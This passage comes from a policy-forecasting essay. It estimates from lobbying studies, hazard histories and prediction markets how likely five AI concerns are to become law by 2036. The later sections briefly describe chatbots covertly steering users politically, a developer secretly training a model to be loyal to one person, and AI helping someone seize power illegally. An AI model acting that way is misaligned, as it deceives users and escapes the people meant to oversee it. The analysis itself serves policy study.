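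Another possible explanation is that laws need more support to pass when they cost companies more. Barring AI from personhood cost companies nothing and required almost no campaign. Publishing safety plans cost developers a little, and the laws requiring it followed years of funded research and a global surge of attention. SB 1047 would have cost them more, and it failed with nearly the same support. The DEFIANCE Act does not fit this explanation, because it would cost legitimate businesses very little and still has not passed.

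The evidence slightly favours the first combination, because the local votes on data centres imposed large costs on a powerful industry that had no way to block them. But that combination, like Kingdon's streams, is easy to fit to the facts afterwards, because nearly every bill faces a governor, a committee chair or a party leader who could stop it. A legislature's rules show in advance who holds that power, but it is harder to judge whether any of those people has a reason to use it.

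## Forecasting which concerns come next

Forecasting is a harder test of an explanation than fitting it to past cases, because a forecaster must commit to a number before anyone knows the outcome. Forecasters usually start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before) and adjust it for the details of the case. Nobody has counted all the fringe concerns about AI, so the base rates have to come from other subjects.

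### How often lobbying changes policy

Most accounts of lobbying cover famous fights, which give a poor idea of how often lobbyists succeed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample instead. They picked organisations from official lobbying records, giving the most active the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to Medicaid's payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers collected 98 issues between 1999 and 2002 and followed each for about four years:

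| Outcome | After two years | After about four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had changed on 41% of the issues by the end of the study. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that a longer study might have found change on more than half. If the slower pace of the last two years had continued, the figure after ten years would have been about 63%.

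That is much too high for a fringe AI concern. Every issue in the sample had at least one professional lobbyist, and lobbying on two-thirds of them had started at least two years before the study began. Most of the disputes were about adjusting existing programmes, so nobody had to persuade Congress that the subject was real. A concern that only a few specialists hold has none of these advantages.

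The figure may be too low because the study covered only federal policy, while an AI concern can also become law in any of fifty states or in the European Union. If twenty legislatures each had an independent 2% chance of acting within a decade, the chance that at least one would act would be 33%. The actual effect of having many legislatures is smaller, because they copy one another and react to the same news, but it helps explain why California appears so often in the record of AI laws.

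### How long early warnings wait

Lobbying records leave out the years before anyone hires a lobbyist. The EU's European Environment Agency has collected hazard histories that begin with the first warning, and its *Twelve late lessons* reports that in many cases effective action took many years.

Asbestos is one of the worst cases of delayed regulation. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs. Britain introduced its first dust controls 33 years later, in 1931, and brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths in 1906, and France banned asbestos some 90 years later. Experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and governments began to phase it out in the 1970s. Governments responded much faster to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage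 the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency dates the warning to 1974, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1987.

These delays are not a base rate either. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, and in most of its cases governments ignored a warning that proved correct. Few of the cases involve mistaken warnings, or correct ones that officials acted on quickly.

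The European Environment Agency's later report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), examines 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated something harmless, and finds only four false alarms, including the sweetener saccharin and the American swine flu scare of 1976. The other 84 include cases that scientists have not settled and alarms that never led to regulation, so the finding does not mean that 95% of warnings are right.

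The length of the delays is a poor guide to AI. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears on average about 40 years after exposure, whereas a fake nude picture does harm at once. But Gee and Greenberg also note that factories kept improving their dust controls, so by the time workers fell ill, nobody could say how dangerous the current conditions were. AI has the same problem, and developers replace their models much faster than factories replaced their ventilation. A careful study of how a chatbot affects its users may describe a product that the company has already withdrawn, and the company can say that the new one is better.

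### Turning signs into a probability

A forecast for a decade implies a forecast for each year. If the rate is constant, a 30% chance of a law within ten years is about 3.5% a year, because a 96.5% chance of no law, repeated ten times, leaves a 70% chance of no law. If five years pass without a law, the chance of one in the remaining five is about 16%. A forecaster who still says 30% at that point has in effect raised their estimate of the yearly chance. Policy moves in bursts, so no real concern has a constant rate, but the calculation at least helps forecasters account for the time left before the deadline.

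The next step is to adjust the base rate for signs of success. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 fringe concerns become law within ten years, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that 60% of the successes had a large donor, compared with 20% of the failures. Then 60 successes and 180 failures had a large donor, so a concern with one has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of becoming law.

Heavy press coverage might also be three times as common among successes as among failures. If having a donor makes coverage no more likely within either group, then 36 of the 60 successes with donors and 36 of the 180 failures with donors also have heavy coverage. A concern with both signs then has a 50% chance of becoming policy, up from 25% with a donor alone. But if every donor pays for coverage, the coverage adds no information, and the chance stays at 25%.

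Funding, staff and coverage tend to arrive together. Donors pay for institutes, whose researchers write reports and talk to journalists. The coverage attracts more donors, as well as students, some of whom go to work for AI companies. A striking new model can bring in all three at once. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern in Washington policy disputes, where sides with plenty of one resource, such as lobbyists, usually had plenty of others, such as campaign money. Someone who counts a concern's donors, insiders and headlines as three separate signs will probably overestimate its chances of becoming policy.

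Money is a weak predictor of lobbying success. According to Chicago Reference's summary of the book, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying. One reason is that a well-funded campaign tends to provoke well-funded opponents.

The president's position was a much stronger sign. Policy changed significantly on 17 issues within two years, and the administration had pushed for change on seven of them, or 41%. It had pushed for change on only five of the other 81, or 6%. Administration support was therefore almost seven times as common on the issues where policy changed, enough to raise a 10% chance to more than 40%. Twelve cases are not many, and presidents may prefer to back changes they expect to pass. Still, in forecasting a federal law, the president's position deserves more weight than a long list of donors.

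### The record of AI policy forecasts

Forecasting platforms ask their users for probabilities and later compare them with events. Few of their questions about AI laws have clear answers yet.

RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models*, asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus whether the Act would regulate the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. The users' final forecast was 99%, and the Act did include such rules. The forecast is less impressive than it looks, because the European Parliament had voted for such rules four months before the question opened, and the law was practically complete by the time of the final forecast.

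In autumn 2025 Metaculus users also gave a 1% chance that the United States would pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that May, so the question evidently excluded such laws. Under a looser definition, the correct answer would have been yes. For its own question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative similarly required that a bill explicitly regulate AI systems, models or development.

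Users of Manifold bet play money on such questions. At some point in 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* showed a 34% chance that a national law imposing safety requirements on AI models would be in force before 2026. No such law was in force by then. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. This forecast scores 0.12, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The market had very few traders, and its other probabilities were inconsistent as a result. It showed a 69% chance of a law before 2029 but only 66% before 2030, although any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030.

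In August 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of a federal mandate for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 at about 35% (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). That is roughly half Manifold's figure for almost the same date. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap.

Another market, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, put the chance of a new federal safety requirement during 2026 at 26%. How it resolves may depend on the legal form of the White House's instruction that frontier developers hire outside auditors.

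All of these questions were about broad laws that officials were already discussing, so they don't test whether forecasters can tell which of many obscure concerns will become law.

Expert surveys reach further ahead. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about "digital minds", or computer systems with subjective experience. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would exist by 2040 and to predict public opinion ten years later. The median forecasts were that 50% of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% would favour civil rights. Respondents gave a median 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics, but the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage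 points.

Nobody can score these forecasts until a digital mind exists and people agree that it is one. Respondents gave only a 40% chance that one would exist by 2040. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider the subject important.

### Five candidates

The estimates below are judgements, and another careful forecaster could easily differ by ten or fifteen percentage points. A law counts if Congress, a US state or the European Union passes it by the end of 2036, even if a court later strikes it down.

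| Concern | Furthest stage by December 2026 | Law that would count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties toward AI systems | Company rule | Any duty to protect an AI system for its own sake | 7% |
| Covert political persuasion by chatbots | Binding law, in part | A ban on hidden political steering, or a duty to disclose it | 45% |
| Powerful models kept for internal use | Binding law, in part | Outside testing or approval before internal use | 50% |
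| AI that does AI research | Company rule | A specific duty to report it or a limit on it | 35% |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Company rule | Specific safeguards against using AI to take power illegally | 10% |

### Legal duties toward AI systems

Model welfare has committed staff at one company and a possible legal template in animal cruelty laws. But it lacks an accepted victim, a test that could show harm, and a large body of funded advocates. As of 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds.

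Legislators would probably resist a ban on cruelty to AI, judging by the state laws against AI personhood. Developers would also resist any duty that affected how they train or copy models.

AI systems might eventually argue for their own protection. Unlike animals, they could do so in fluent English to millions of people. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median chance of 80% that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently claim a right to legal protection ten years after the first one was created. But a legislator who thinks a company trained its system to make such claims will discount them. Public sympathy might not be enough either. Some respondents pointed out that people who condemn factory farms still buy meat from them.

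The estimate should rise if large rivals copied Anthropic's rules. If such copying were three times as likely when a law is coming as when one is not, the estimate would rise from 7% to about 18%. A test of consciousness that most scientists accepted would change the estimate more, up or down depending on the results.

### Covert political persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot's developer, or someone with access to its instructions, could secretly make it favour one party in its answers. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

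Existing laws cover part of the problem. A 2018 California law forbids people to use a bot to influence a vote while deceiving voters about whether it is a bot. The law does not cover a chatbot with secret political instructions if everyone knows it is a machine. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a small shift in someone's vote may not count as significant harm.

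Researchers can measure a chatbot's slant by asking it the same questions many times, much as auditors test hiring software. They would then face a familiar dispute over what counts as neutral. Showing that hidden steering changes votes is also harder than showing that it occurs.

For a concern like this one, which officials have noticed and existing law partly covers, a 20% chance of success is a reasonable starting point, or odds of one to four. Legislators could imagine themselves as the victims, which helped election deepfake laws spread. If that triples the odds here, they become three to four, or 43%. The existing California law raises the odds slightly, and the weak evidence of harm lowers them by about the same amount. The final estimate is about 45%.

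Developers and free-speech groups would be the main opponents. Courts might side with them, as they have on election deepfakes, but the forecast is only about whether a law passes. The estimate should rise sharply if a leak shows, shortly before a close election, that a chatbot was instructed to favour a candidate, and fall if the Supreme Court gives chatbots' political answers full constitutional protection.

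### Powerful models kept for internal use

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time its staff and agents may have access to abilities that no outsider has tested. California's law on frontier developers already requires large companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state. It is unclear whether any legislature will require outside checks.

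This concern has more in its favour than the other four. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare website involved an internal model without the usual safeguards, so a government has already been the victim of a real incident. Funded organisations have proposals ready, and company staff have warned about the danger. The existing duty to report is an obvious thing to extend.

Secrecy is the main obstacle, because legislators depend on companies or whistleblowers to learn what an unreleased model can do. Developers would also oppose a check that slowed their research, and could argue that such a check would help foreign competitors. A rule that requires approval before release, like the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, doesn't limit a model that its developer never releases, and may give the developer a reason to keep it private.

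A serious injury caused by an unreleased model would justify an estimate well above 50%. A federal law that barred states from requiring outside audits, without requiring them itself, would block the legislatures most likely to act and should cut the estimate by at least half.

### AI that does AI research

Good's 1965 paper contained the central worry, that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". By 2025, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included testing for the ability to automate AI research. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so these tests may already have some indirect legal force.

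Donors, specialists and company insiders all take this concern seriously, but these signs tend to appear together, so they deserve less weight than three independent signs would. There is no victim, and investors and most politicians see faster research as success. Even a good measurement would be hard to interpret, because a company can use AI for most of its programming without progressing much faster.

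Every leading developer would resist a limit, and so would officials who fear falling behind China. A reporting requirement is much more likely, because it would add only one item to documents that companies already write. It accounts for most of the 35%. The chance of a limit is perhaps 10%.

The event to watch for is a developer's admission that its models made most of the discoveries behind a new system, especially one that arrived much sooner than expected. Several more generations of models without clear acceleration should lower the estimate.

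### AI-assisted seizure of power

Someone who tries to take or keep power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because those people refuse. AI systems that could do their work might remove that obstacle. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published an analysis of the danger, including the possibility of a developer secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids the model to help any group seize illegitimate and extreme power.

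The concern has little support apart from a few specialists and that company rule. In MIT's mapping of governance documents, concentration of power was among the least-covered risks. Opponents can also say that treason and rebellion are already crimes, much as Russia said that the laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

Presidents and military leaders would be among the people with the most to lose from strict safeguards. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of policy change within two years was 24% when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was. A party out of power might take up the subject but would have less reason to pursue it after winning an election.

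Legislators cannot wait for the worst incident in this case, because a successful seizure of power could leave no independent legislature to respond. Only a failed attempt, or the discovery of a hidden loyalty in a model that a government was using, could serve as a warning. If such an event were five times as likely when a law was going to pass as when it was not, seeing one would raise the estimated chance of a law from 10% to about 36%.
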